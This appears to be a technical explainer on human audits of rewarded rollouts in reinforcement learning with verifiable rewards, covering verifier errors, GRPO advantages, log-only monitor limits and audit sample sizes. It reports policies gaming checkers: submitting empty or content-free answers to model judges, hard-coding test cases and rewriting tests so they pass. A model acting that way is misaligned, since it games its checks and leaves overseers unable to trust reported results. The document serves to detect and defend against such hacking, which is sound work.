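# Human audits of high-reward rollouts in mathematics reinforcement learning runs

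## What a rollout audit is and why the training logs cannot replace it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer. The model writes many solutions, an automatic checker called the verifier rewards those whose final answer it accepts, and training makes similar solutions more likely. The reward takes little computation and needs no human annotation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR.

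People audit high-reward rollouts because the verifier can be wrong. A rollout is one complete solution that the model writes for one problem during training. While the run is still going, auditors sample the rollouts that earned reward and judge for themselves whether each one is correct.

### One training step

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the training set has 5,050 as the reference answer, which the verifier treats as correct. The policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over possible rollouts) generates eight rollouts for this problem, which together form a group.

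The verifier checks only each rollout's final answer, as *Know What You Know* (2026) states in describing its method. A page of faulty algebra that ends in the correct answer, 5,050, therefore earns the same reward as a clean derivation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the published recipe for an open language model, describes a typical design for mathematics. Its verifier normalises the answer, compares it with the reference using SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

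Say the verifier accepts three of the eight. The problem's pass rate in this step is then 3/8. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its own group. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) writes the rule as

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the rollout's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three acceptances in eight, μ is 0.375 and σ about 0.48, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The update then raises the probability of the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. GRPO also clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which limits how far a single update can push the policy. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group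 gives the update no direction.

Only the verifier in this chain checks whether an answer is correct. If one of the three accepted rollouts ends in a wrong number that the verifier missed, its advantage is also +1.29, and training reinforces it as strongly as the two correct ones.

### How verifiers err

A false positive is a wrong final answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects. A rollout that ends in a false positive is an accepted error, and the hacked share, q, is the fraction of rewarded rollouts that are accepted errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer with invalid reasoning could also count as a false positive, but the definitions here concern only the final answer.

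The hacked share, q, differs from the false-positive rate, which is the fraction of wrong answers that earn reward. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts are correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. It accepts 216 rollouts, 16 of them wrong, so q is about 7.4%. If the policy improves until 800 of the 1,000 are correct, the same verifier accepts only 4 wrong ones and q drops to 0.5%. The hacked share depends on the policy as well as the verifier, so it has to be measured on the current policy's rollouts.

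A rule-based verifier, one of the two main kinds, applies hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. When it errs, it usually rejects a correct answer, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They tested three popular rule-based verifiers on mathematics datasets and found that more than 99% of accepted answers were correct, but that the verifiers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and found that some checkers accept an expression but reject it when a full stop is added.

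Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of the four checkers in Xin's audit allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand between answer and reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin measured how often each checker accepted answers that were off by one. This checker accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all such answers.

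A model judge is a language model that reads the problem, the reference and the response and decides whether the answer is right. It can handle "180 minutes", but it can also accept a response with no answer in it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of judges with content-free responses on five reasoning benchmarks, three of them mathematical. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct accepted the words "Thought process:" roughly 60 to 90% of the time. Model judges also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, compared with zero and 10.4% for a rule-based checker.

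The harm from a false positive depends on whether the policy can learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi read the evidence as showing that random errors mostly slow learning, because no way of writing consistently gains from them. Training can reinforce an exploit, however, because it is a repeatable way of producing accepted errors. The survey describes a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. The policy did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time.

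For the same reason, a verifier's good score before training is only weak evidence that it will work well during training. The 99% figure for rule-based verifiers comes from a fixed set of answers, but training shifts the policy's answers towards whatever earns reward.

### What an audit adds

An audit labels a rollout correct or incorrect without relying on the verifier. To keep the label independent, the auditor has to work from the problem. A more careful comparison of the rollout's answer with the stored reference will catch the colon and off-by-one errors, but it will miss every case where the reference is wrong.

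A model that judges rollouts in place of a human reader can have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an outside judge of their training runs and compared its judgments with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the annotators, like GPT-4o, judged each response against the given target answer. Their agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell whether two answers match, but it doesn't show whether the targets were right.

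An audit of rewarded rollouts can find errors that the grader accepted, but it misses false negatives (correct solutions that the grader rejected) because it never samples rejected rollouts.

### Why expected reward is blind to the hacked share

Even without an audit, a training run records rewards, pass rates, response lengths, gradients and the full text of every rollout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no statistic computed from this record can be guaranteed, in general, to replace a person reading the rollouts.

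Their argument starts from the quantity that training maximises. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout. Because reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, expected reward simply is p. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the accepted rollouts split into two parts:

- accepted errors, with probability p × q
- correct answers, with probability p × (1 − q)

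Mean reward counts all rewarded rollouts, whether they are correct or not. Suppose the share of rollouts that receive reward, p, rises from 0.40 to 0.80 over a run, while the share of those rewarded rollouts that are wrong, q, rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Mean reward doubles, but the probability that a rollout is both rewarded and correct falls from 0.36 to 0.32.

Correctness falls whenever the loss from a worsening mix of accepted responses outweighs the gain from more acceptances. Moya and colleagues write this as p·(dq/dt) > (1 − q)·(dp/dt). They also produced the effect with GRPO on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, although the task was replacing digits according to given rules rather than solving mathematics problems. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the output, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds, the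 verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. Moya and colleagues designed the set-up to invite hacking and started from a model they had already trained on a mixture that included hacks, so the results show how far reward and correctness can diverge but are little evidence of how often they do.

### A toy problem with three answers

A small example shows why the rest of the record does not help. The stored reference answer to a problem is 10,000, and the policy answers 10,000 with probability 30%, 10,001 with probability 20% and 5,000 with probability 50%. The verifier has the loose tolerance that Xin found, so it accepts the first two answers and rejects 5,000.

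Both accepted answers, 10,000 and 10,001, might count as correct. Alternatively, only 10,000 might be correct, or the reference might be wrong and only 10,001 correct. The verifier's behavior is consistent with all three possibilities.

Moya and colleagues give equations for training on a problem with three responses, where the policy has one adjustable score per response and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The equations give the following figures for this starting point and for the moment when acceptance reaches about 99%.

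| | Reward, start → later | Hacked share, start → later | Correct answers, start → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient world | 50% → 99% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 99% |
| 10,000 world | 50% → 99% | 40% → 18% | 30% → 81% |
| 10,001 world | 50% → 99% | 60% → 82% | 20% → 18% |

The reward column is the same in every row, and so is the policy's behaviour. In each world, the policy ends up answering 10,000 about 81% of the time and 10,001 about 18% of the time, because training favours whichever accepted answer was more common at the start. This favours the correct answer in the world where it is 10,000. Where it is 10,001, its share first rises slightly, to about 28%, as the rejected answer becomes less frequent, then falls as the more common error replaces it. Moya and colleagues offer these equations as an illustration of one mechanism, and larger models need not follow them.

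The claim that the logs are identical does not depend on the equations. If two runs start from the same policy with the same random draws, one in the 10,000 world and one in the 10,001 world, both select the same problem and sample the same rollout. The verifier is the same program in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict. Both runs then make the same update and add the same line to the log, so they begin the next step in the same state. By induction, the logs agree for the whole run, however long it lasts and however much the engineers record.

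**Detection (Proposition 4.1).** A monitor here is any algorithm whose only input is the log. Its task is to raise an alarm if accepted errors exist. The lenient world has none and the 10,000 world has some, but their logs are identical, so the monitor must respond the same way in both. It either raises a false alarm in the lenient world or misses the errors in the 10,000 world. A monitor that uses randomness does no better, because its detection rate in the 10,000 world equals its false-alarm rate in the lenient world.

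**Identification (Proposition 4.2).** Suppose the monitor is given the information that accepted errors exist, which rules out the lenient world. It must still classify 10,001 as correct or incorrect. The answer is incorrect in the 10,000 world and correct in the 10,001 world, but the monitor's prediction is the same in both. Its error probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, and its worst-case error rate is no better than a coin toss.

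Moya and colleagues show that a controller using only the training log cannot always lower the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct answers (Proposition 4.3). In the world where the correct answer is 10,000, the correction must lower the probability of 10,001 but not of 10,000. In the world where the correct answer is 10,001, it must do the reverse. The log is the same in both worlds, so the controller applies the same correction in both and fails in one of them.

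The third result concerns the KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy. Moya and colleagues show that it limits damage. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is K, the probability of accepted errors can differ from the reference policy's by at most the square root of K/2, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of no more than 10 percentage points. But the penalty limits movement equally in every direction, including towards correct answers.

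What breaks the tie is a label from outside. Suppose the problem reads: "How many whole numbers are there from 0 to 10,000, counting both ends?" A person who counts gets 10,001, since zero is one of them. The reference is wrong, and the policy's favourite answer is an accepted error. That judgement eliminates the lenient world and the 10,000 world at once. (Moya and colleagues go on to build a correction to training from labels of this sort.)

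In the formal setting, n distinct accepted rollouts allow 2ⁿ combinations of correct and incorrect. Each label only halves that number, so one label doesn't show which of the other rollouts are correct. A human reader can usually learn more from a rollout by seeing why its answer is wrong. For example, a reader who notices that the reference answer omits zero from a count can check other counting problems for the same mistake.

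### How far the result reaches

The propositions are worst-case claims that no monitor can guarantee success under every truth compatible with the verifier. Moya and colleagues state explicitly that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. The proofs treat the problem text as symbols whose relation to correctness is unknown. Someone who knows mathematics can immediately rule out most of the truths the proofs allow, so the theorem no longer applies to that person. An auditor does this by reading rollouts from the same log and adding only knowledge of mathematics. The proofs don't require that knowledge to be human, so a second model that solves the problems independently would also count as an outside source, to the extent that its errors differ from the verifier's.

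The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct answer is false for real verifiers, but dropping it does not make the logs sufficient. Allowing false negatives only adds to the possibilities that the monitor already could not tell apart. It also makes a reward curve harder to interpret, because reward can rise without any change in the mathematics. For example, a policy that stops ending its answers with a full stop will score better with some of Xin's checkers. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting English.

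Engineers do notice exploits from the logs. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a model judge that they had fine-tuned for the purpose, the training reward surged at around iteration 450. In a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, where the judge rewarded stock opening phrases, response length collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens. Engineers can recognize such signs because they know things that the verifier does not check, such as that a competition problem rarely has a 30-token solution. These signs are good reasons to read particular rollouts, but they cannot establish that a policy is exploiting the judge, because reward also surges when a policy learns to format its answers or learns some mathematics. Huang and colleagues established that their surge was false by having GPT-4o score fresh responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and then by looking at the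 responses, many of which were a single "{" or long gibberish.

An accepted error can also leave no such sign. A rollout with the answer 10,000 to the counting problem may have ordinary length and form, and its working may be tidy and sound except for the missing zero. Its answer still matches the reference.

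## How many rollouts must be read to find a rare exploit

Auditors can find an accepted error that looks ordinary in the logs only by reading the rollout. Reading is slow, so they take a sample, and its size determines which exploits they are likely to catch. The required sample size depends mainly on the hacked share, q.

### The chance of seeing at least one accepted error

Suppose auditors draw n rewarded rollouts at random. Each one is correct with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, all n are correct with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one accepted error is

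P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, auditors need n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) readings, rounded up.

| Hacked share, q | Chance with 50 readings | Chance with 300 readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 29,956 |

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The required number of rollouts is therefore about 3/q, so finding an exploit that is ten times rarer requires reading about ten times as many rollouts.

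The formula holds only if the reader recognises every accepted error. If readers miss half of them, q becomes q/2 and the required number of readings roughly doubles. One sighting may also be too few, because a single wrong answer could be an isolated mistake. Auditors need to read 473 rewarded rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least twice when it makes up 1% of them, compared with 299 to see it at least once.

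Small batches require slightly fewer readings because auditors don't read the same rollout twice. In a batch of 1,000 rewarded rollouts with 10 accepted errors, reading 258 rollouts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

### What a nearly clean audit can exclude

If auditors read n rollouts and find nothing, the same algebra gives an upper limit on q. A hacked share of 3/n would produce at least one accepted error about 95% of the time, so auditors can rule out a larger share with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean rollouts, auditors can rule out a hacked share above about 3%, and after 300 they can rule out one above about 1%. They can still miss a smaller exploit. If q is 1%, auditors who read 100 rollouts will find nothing 37% of the time.

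When auditors find k errors in n readings, an exact binomial interval (also called a Clopper–Pearson interval) gives lower and upper limits for the true error rate. The upper limit is the rate at which they would find k or fewer errors 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which they would find k or more 2.5% of the time. The shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for rare events. For 2 errors in 101 readings, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate cannot be negative. The exact interval is 0.24% to 7.0%.

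Those counts come from an audit by Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to disprove false conjectures, which they made by removing one hypothesis from a true theorem. The model writes each counterexample as a line of Python, and a separate program for each conjecture checks whether it satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion. One of the researchers judged 101 accepted counterexamples and found two invalid. One did not violate the conclusion, and the other contained a malformed field (a field is an algebraic structure in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

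The audit rules out a hacked share above about 7% for these outputs, but 5% remains plausible because it would produce two or fewer errors in 101 readings about 11% of the time. Narrowing the interval to roughly one percentage point either side of 2% would take about 750 readings.

Zouak and colleagues also found no evidence of reward hacking in 101 accepted answers. By the rule of three, an exploit could still account for up to about 3% of accepted answers. That limit is more reassuring than it would be early in a run, because most of the answers came from models that had finished reinforcement learning, and an exploit that training favoured would have had about 1,750 steps to become more common. But the answers were to held-out conjectures, each with its own checking program, so they would not reveal a flaw in the program for one training conjecture.

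The answers the auditor read also differ from those that training rewarded. Under the published formula for one of the two rewards, the model earns full reward for any counterexample that violates the conclusion, even if it breaks one of the remaining hypotheses. On the test set, 59% of that model's answers violated the conclusion, but only 50% also satisfied every hypothesis. So roughly 15% of the answers that would earn full reward fail the program's complete check, and an audit of the training reward would have to include them.

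An audit of code is larger but harder to interpret. Wu, Li and colleagues (*X-Coder*, 2026) trained models on synthetic competitive-programming tasks and then read 700 solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, most often hard-coded sample inputs and outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, leaving one hack among the 566 solutions that passed.

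One solution in 566 gives an exact confidence interval of 0.004% to 0.98%, but that solution also contained a correct general algorithm, so it was not an accepted error. The audit found no accepted errors of this kind, and the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 0.5%. The denominator of 566 may be too high, because it implies that 81% of the 700 solutions passed, while the best average pass rate Wu and colleagues report on this version of the benchmark is 63.4%. At that rate, about 444 solutions would have passed and the upper limit would be about 0.7%.

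The limit applies only to recognisable hacks, because the readers looked for hacking patterns and would not have counted a program that passed the tests but contained an ordinary error. It also does not apply to the training reward, which was the fraction of tests passed. A program that hard-codes a few cases could fail the benchmark and still earn partial reward in training. The 60 attempts are useful evidence, and readers who sampled only passing solutions would have seen just one of them.

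### How often verifiers accept wrong answers

Zouak and colleagues call their 2 in 101 a "false-accept rate", but its denominator is accepted answers, so it estimates q, not the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate also depends on what share of all answers the verifier accepts, which the audit doesn't measure because the researchers chose how many accepted and rejected answers to read. They read 76 rejected answers and confirmed 74 as wrong. Together, these counts would imply a false-positive rate of about 2% if the verifier accepted half of all answers, and about 15% if it accepted 90%.

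Published error rates mix the two denominators, but the table separates them. Except for those from the counterexample audit, the figures come from a survey compiled by Gupta and Joshi.

| Type of verifier | Share of wrong answers it accepts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers, mathematics | 0% on MATH-500 | at most 1% |
| Symbolic program for each conjecture, mathematics | not measured | 2.0% (Zouak and colleagues) |
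| Translation into a formal statement, then proof | not given | 15.5% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | not given |
| Model judges, responses with no content | 6.0% to 80.6% on average, by model | not applicable |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | not given |
| Unit tests, code (MBPP) | 15.3%, though only about half of these were wrong on inspection | not given |

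To plan an audit from a false-positive rate f, auditors also need the false-negative rate m and the fraction c of all rollouts that are correct. Then

q = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − m)c]

For the model judge on MATH-500, m is 16.2%. If half of the policy's rollouts are correct, q is about 29%, and nine readings give a 95% chance of finding an accepted error. If 90% are correct, q is about 4.3%, and the same chance takes 69 readings. The reward model has a much lower false-positive rate but rejects 39.2% of correct answers. If only 10% of rollouts were correct, its hacked share would still be about 23%.

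These calculations hold the verifier's error rates fixed, but those rates may change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers had a false-positive rate of 32% on answers from weak models and 83% on answers from strong ones, although the study did not involve reinforcement learning.

A high background rate of accepted errors makes exploits harder to recognise. With the judge above, auditors will find a wrong answer within a few rollouts whether or not the policy has learned to exploit anything. For planning, q should therefore be the share of rewarded rollouts that use the particular exploit, and auditors must read enough of these to notice what they have in common.

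### Rollouts on the same problem

The formulas assume independent draws, but rollouts in the same group share a problem. If that problem's reference answer is wrong, as in the counting problem that omitted zero, every rollout rewarded for matching it has a wrong answer that was marked correct, so reading eight of them adds little to reading one.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly errors cluster in this way. It is 0 when errors fall independently of the group and 1 when every group is either all errors or free of them. If auditors read k rollouts per problem, they divide the total by the design effect,

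1 + (k − 1)ρ

to get the effective sample size. This is the number of independent readings that would estimate the error rate equally precisely.

Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for verifier failures from Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, who sampled 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B on three mathematics datasets. With eight rollouts per problem, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71. Reading 400 rollouts from 50 problems is then as informative as reading about 85 independent rollouts. Xin's 95% interval for the correlation, 0.50 to 0.56, gives a range of 81 to 89 independent rollouts.

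Xin's correlation is only a rough guide for audits of rewarded rollouts because it covers all verifier errors, including correct answers that the verifier rejects. The correlation for wrong answers that the verifier accepts could be higher or lower. The study also pools easy and hard problems, which can make errors cluster even if they are independent within each problem. Either kind of clustering makes extra readings from the same group less informative, so the cause matters little to an auditor.

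The correlation varies considerably with the form of the answer. Xin found that it was about zero for answers with text units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. An incomplete run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.66 overall, but that model was also compressed, so the difference may not come from its size. A small audit can't estimate the correlation reliably. Xin's estimate for answers that were large numbers rose from zero with 29 groups to 0.66 with 243.

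Clustering also lowers the chance of detection, but the effective sample size gives only an approximation of how much. At q = 1%, 400 independent readings have a 98% chance of including an accepted error. Using the effective sample size of 85 in the formula gives 57%. A beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation, which lets the error rate vary between problems, gives about 73%. In the extreme case where errors always fill whole groups, the 50 problems count as 50 readings and the chance is 39%.

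Auditors can avoid most of this loss by reading one rollout per problem. If they take two, the design effect with Xin's correlation is 1.53, so 400 readings are worth about 261. A random draw from a pool that covers thousands of problems will rarely pick the same problem twice and needs almost no correction. (Taking one rollout from every problem changes how much each rollout counts, so an estimate of q then needs weights.)

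Wu and colleagues read four solutions to each of 175 problems. If hacks in code cluster within problems as strongly as verifier errors did in Xin's mathematics data, their 566 passing solutions give about as much information as 220 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of accepted hacks then rises from 0.5% to about 1.4%.

### Small audits repeated during a run

If the share of hacked rollouts stays at 0.1%, auditors need to read about 3,000 rollouts, which few teams will do. But the share grows when training reinforces the exploit. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 steps, and auditors read 50 rewarded rollouts from different problems every 20 steps.

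| Training step | Hacked share | Chance that this audit finds it | Chance that auditors have found it by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 18% | 30% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 33% | 53% |
| 80 | 1.6% | 55% | 79% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 80% | 96% |

The last column is 1 minus the product of the chances that each audit so far missed the exploit. By step 100, auditors have read 300 rollouts. If the exploit's share had been a constant 0.1%, they would have had only a 26% chance of finding it in that many rollouts.

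Most of the chance of detection comes from the latest audits, when the exploit is most common. For any starting share, auditors who read n rollouts per doubling reach a 95% chance of detection when q is about 1.5/n, which is 3% for audits of 50. Audits of 100 reach a 95% chance one doubling earlier, at step 80. A lower starting share delays detection, but the exploit is no more common when auditors find it.

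Faster growth makes the interval between audits more important than their size. If the exploit doubles every 5 steps, it grows from 1.6% at step 20 to about 26% at step 40. The audits at steps 0 and 20 have a combined 58% chance of catching it. The audit at step 40 will almost certainly catch it, but by then about a quarter of the rewarded rollouts are wrong.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how an exploit grows on an arithmetic task, although the exploit is in code. The researchers gave models a set of numbers to combine into a target value, along with a solution file and a test file. A model could solve the problem, or it could change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passed. A separate program checked the arithmetic against the original problem, so the researchers could count hacks exactly.

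The models were first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained hacks. The hacking rate was near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but susceptible models learned the exploit within 100 steps. In two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80 to 90% of rollouts. If the rate grew exponentially from 0.1% to 10% over 100 steps, it would double about every 15 steps. Reading 50 rollouts every 20 steps would then give a 96% chance of finding at least one hack by step 80, when about 4% of rollouts would contain one.

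In experiments with three smaller models and a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples contained hacks than when 5% did. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%. That is a much smaller problem for training than a rate of 90%, but reading 50 rollouts would almost certainly uncover a hack at either rate.

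Policies trained against model judges in mathematics have learned exploits at comparable speeds. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which took over within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, so a clean audit of one run is weak evidence about a repeat with a different random seed. Outside mathematics, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

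These times show when an exploit became noticeable, and its growth before then may not have been steady. The policy may not find the exploit for hundreds of steps, so clean early audits don't show that later ones will be clean. Gupta and Joshi also describe hacking in code that declined after failed attempts and returned once the policy succeeded. Audits that stop after a few clean results would miss both patterns.

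Some accepted errors do not grow. With leaky tests for code, their share of reward stayed level over 800 training steps. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, six of eight models never learned to hack, and Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even with the fine-tuning. If an exploit stays at 0.1% of rewarded rollouts, auditing 50 of them every 20 steps takes 60 rounds, or about 1,200 steps, to reach a 95% chance of detection. At that rate, the exploit also has little effect on training, because so few rewarded rollouts use it.

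### Estimating a rare exploit by importance sampling

Importance sampling offers a way to estimate a very small exploit rate without reading tens of thousands of rollouts. Instead of drawing from the policy, researchers draw from a second distribution that produces the exploit often, such as a model fine-tuned to use it. They then correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of rollout x under the policy and g(x) its probability under the second distribution, each exploiting rollout receives the weight

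w(x) = p(x) / g(x)

The average of these weights over all draws, with rollouts that do not use the exploit counted as zero, estimates how often the policy itself would use the exploit.

Suppose the policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts and the second model uses it in half of its rollouts. In the simplest case, every exploiting rollout has a weight of 1/5,000. About 50 of 100 draws from the second model contain the exploit, so the estimate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000. With direct sampling from the policy, an auditor would have to read almost 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

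In practice, the weights vary enormously because the probability of a rollout is a product over hundreds or thousands of tokens. If the second model uses the exploit in a different style from the policy, most draws receive weights close to zero. The correct average then depends on rare draws with very large weights, which a limited sample will usually miss, making the estimate too low. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has used importance sampling to estimate exploit rates on coding tasks and reported underestimates early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

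The method also requires a model that already produces the exploit and a way to recognise the exploit in each draw. It can track a known weakness, such as a judge that accepts empty answers, at rates far below what readers could measure. But finding an exploit that nobody has thought of still requires reading rollouts from the policy itself.

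## Choosing rollouts by reward and advantage

Auditors can choose which of the policy's rollouts to read using the reward and advantage logged for each one during training, instead of reading at random. The reward narrows down which rollouts could contain accepted errors, and the advantage shows which of those errors would change the policy most.

### What the reward narrows down

Every accepted error has earned reward, so auditors looking for one can skip the rejected rollouts. Suppose the verifier rewards half of all rollouts, and 0.5% of all rollouts are accepted errors. Then 1% of the rewarded rollouts are accepted errors, and auditors need to read 299 rollouts instead of 598 for a 95% chance of finding one. The saving shrinks as the policy improves. If the verifier rewards 90% of rollouts, skipping the rest saves only about a tenth of the reading.

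Ranking rewarded rollouts by reward usually doesn't narrow the selection further. If reward is 0 or 1, they all tie, and a format bonus often doesn't break the tie. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on two coding tasks. One task gave a reward of 1.2 for passing the test, 0.2 for well-formed output that failed it and 0 for malformed output, so every rollout that passed had the same top score.

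If a rollout can be accepted as correct without earning the format bonus, ranking by reward puts well-formatted rollouts above other accepted ones. If a model judge accepted a lone "{", for example, that rollout would get the point for correctness but no format bonus, so auditors who start from the top would read it after the accepted rollouts that earned the bonus.

Graded scores, such as a reward model's mark between 0 and 1, can be used to rank rollouts. The top-ranked rollouts are worth reading because they include both the best solutions and those that the scorer overrates most. But a high score does not show how strongly training reinforces a rollout. For example, if all eight rollouts in a group score 0.95, training reinforces none of them.

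### Why a lone success matters most

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, simplify the advantage formula for rewards that take only two values. If the verifier accepts n⁺ rollouts in a group and rejects n⁻, each accepted rollout has advantage √(n⁻/n⁺) and each rejected one −√(n⁺/n⁻). For a group of eight, this gives:

| Accepted rollouts | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Accepted rollout, without dividing by the standard deviation |
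|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of 2.65, seven times the 0.38 that each success has when there are seven. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47 and 0.35.) The seven successes together receive as much positive advantage as the lone one, but auditors would have to read seven rollouts instead of one to check it. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that with a single success, the success part of the update depends on that one rollout. If the verifier was wrong to accept it, everything that the group reinforces is wrong.

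False acceptances make up a larger share of accepted rollouts on hard problems, just as hacked rollouts do when the policy is weak. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 0.5% of wrong ones, about a third of the accepted rollouts are wrong.

Lucky guesses collect there too. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the answers in MATH-7.5K, a training set of about 7,500 competition problems, are whole numbers between −10 and 10. On these problems, a policy that guesses at random among those 21 numbers is right 4.8% of the time, so a group of eight rollouts contains exactly one correct answer about 27% of the time. Answering "2" to every problem in the set scores 2.69%. A lucky guess doesn't count towards the hacked share because its answer is right, but training still reinforces guessing, so auditors should record lucky guesses separately.

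Some training algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantage of an accepted rollout is then the fraction of its group that the verifier rejected. In groups of eight, a lone success still has seven times the advantage of a success in a group with seven, but only 1.75 times that of a success in an evenly split group, down from 2.65 times with the division. The division has a larger effect in larger groups. In a group of 64, a lone success has about 8 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group under standard GRPO, and about twice as much without the division. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) traces this to the term √((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as the pass rate p approaches zero. In runs without the division, auditors have less reason to concentrate on the hardest problems.

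### Evidence that low-pass groups are worth reading

Li and colleagues tested this kind of targeting during training, but on code and with an automatic check instead of human readers. In their LeetCode task, a quick test rewarded solutions, and the policy could exploit it by defining its own test function. A stronger check ran the real tests on about a third of the accepted rollouts. One design checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest accepted rollouts, and the other took groups in random order.

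In the first five steps, 55 to 63% of the checks in low-pass groups caught a hack, compared with 44 to 46% in random groups. The gain in yield is modest, but hacks in low-pass groups also tend to have higher advantages. With the same heavy penalty for caught hacks in both designs, hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three low-pass runs but ended at 36 to 52% of rollouts with random groups. About a quarter of rollouts were already hacks when these runs began, so the experiment does not measure how well the method finds a rare exploit.

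Li and colleagues also derive when this order is best. In their simplest case, a group's accepted rollouts are either all hacks or all correct, and the value of checking one is proportional to its advantage multiplied by the probability that they are hacks. In groups of eight, hacks would have to be seven times as likely in a group with seven accepted rollouts as in a group with one for checking a rollout from either group to be equally valuable.

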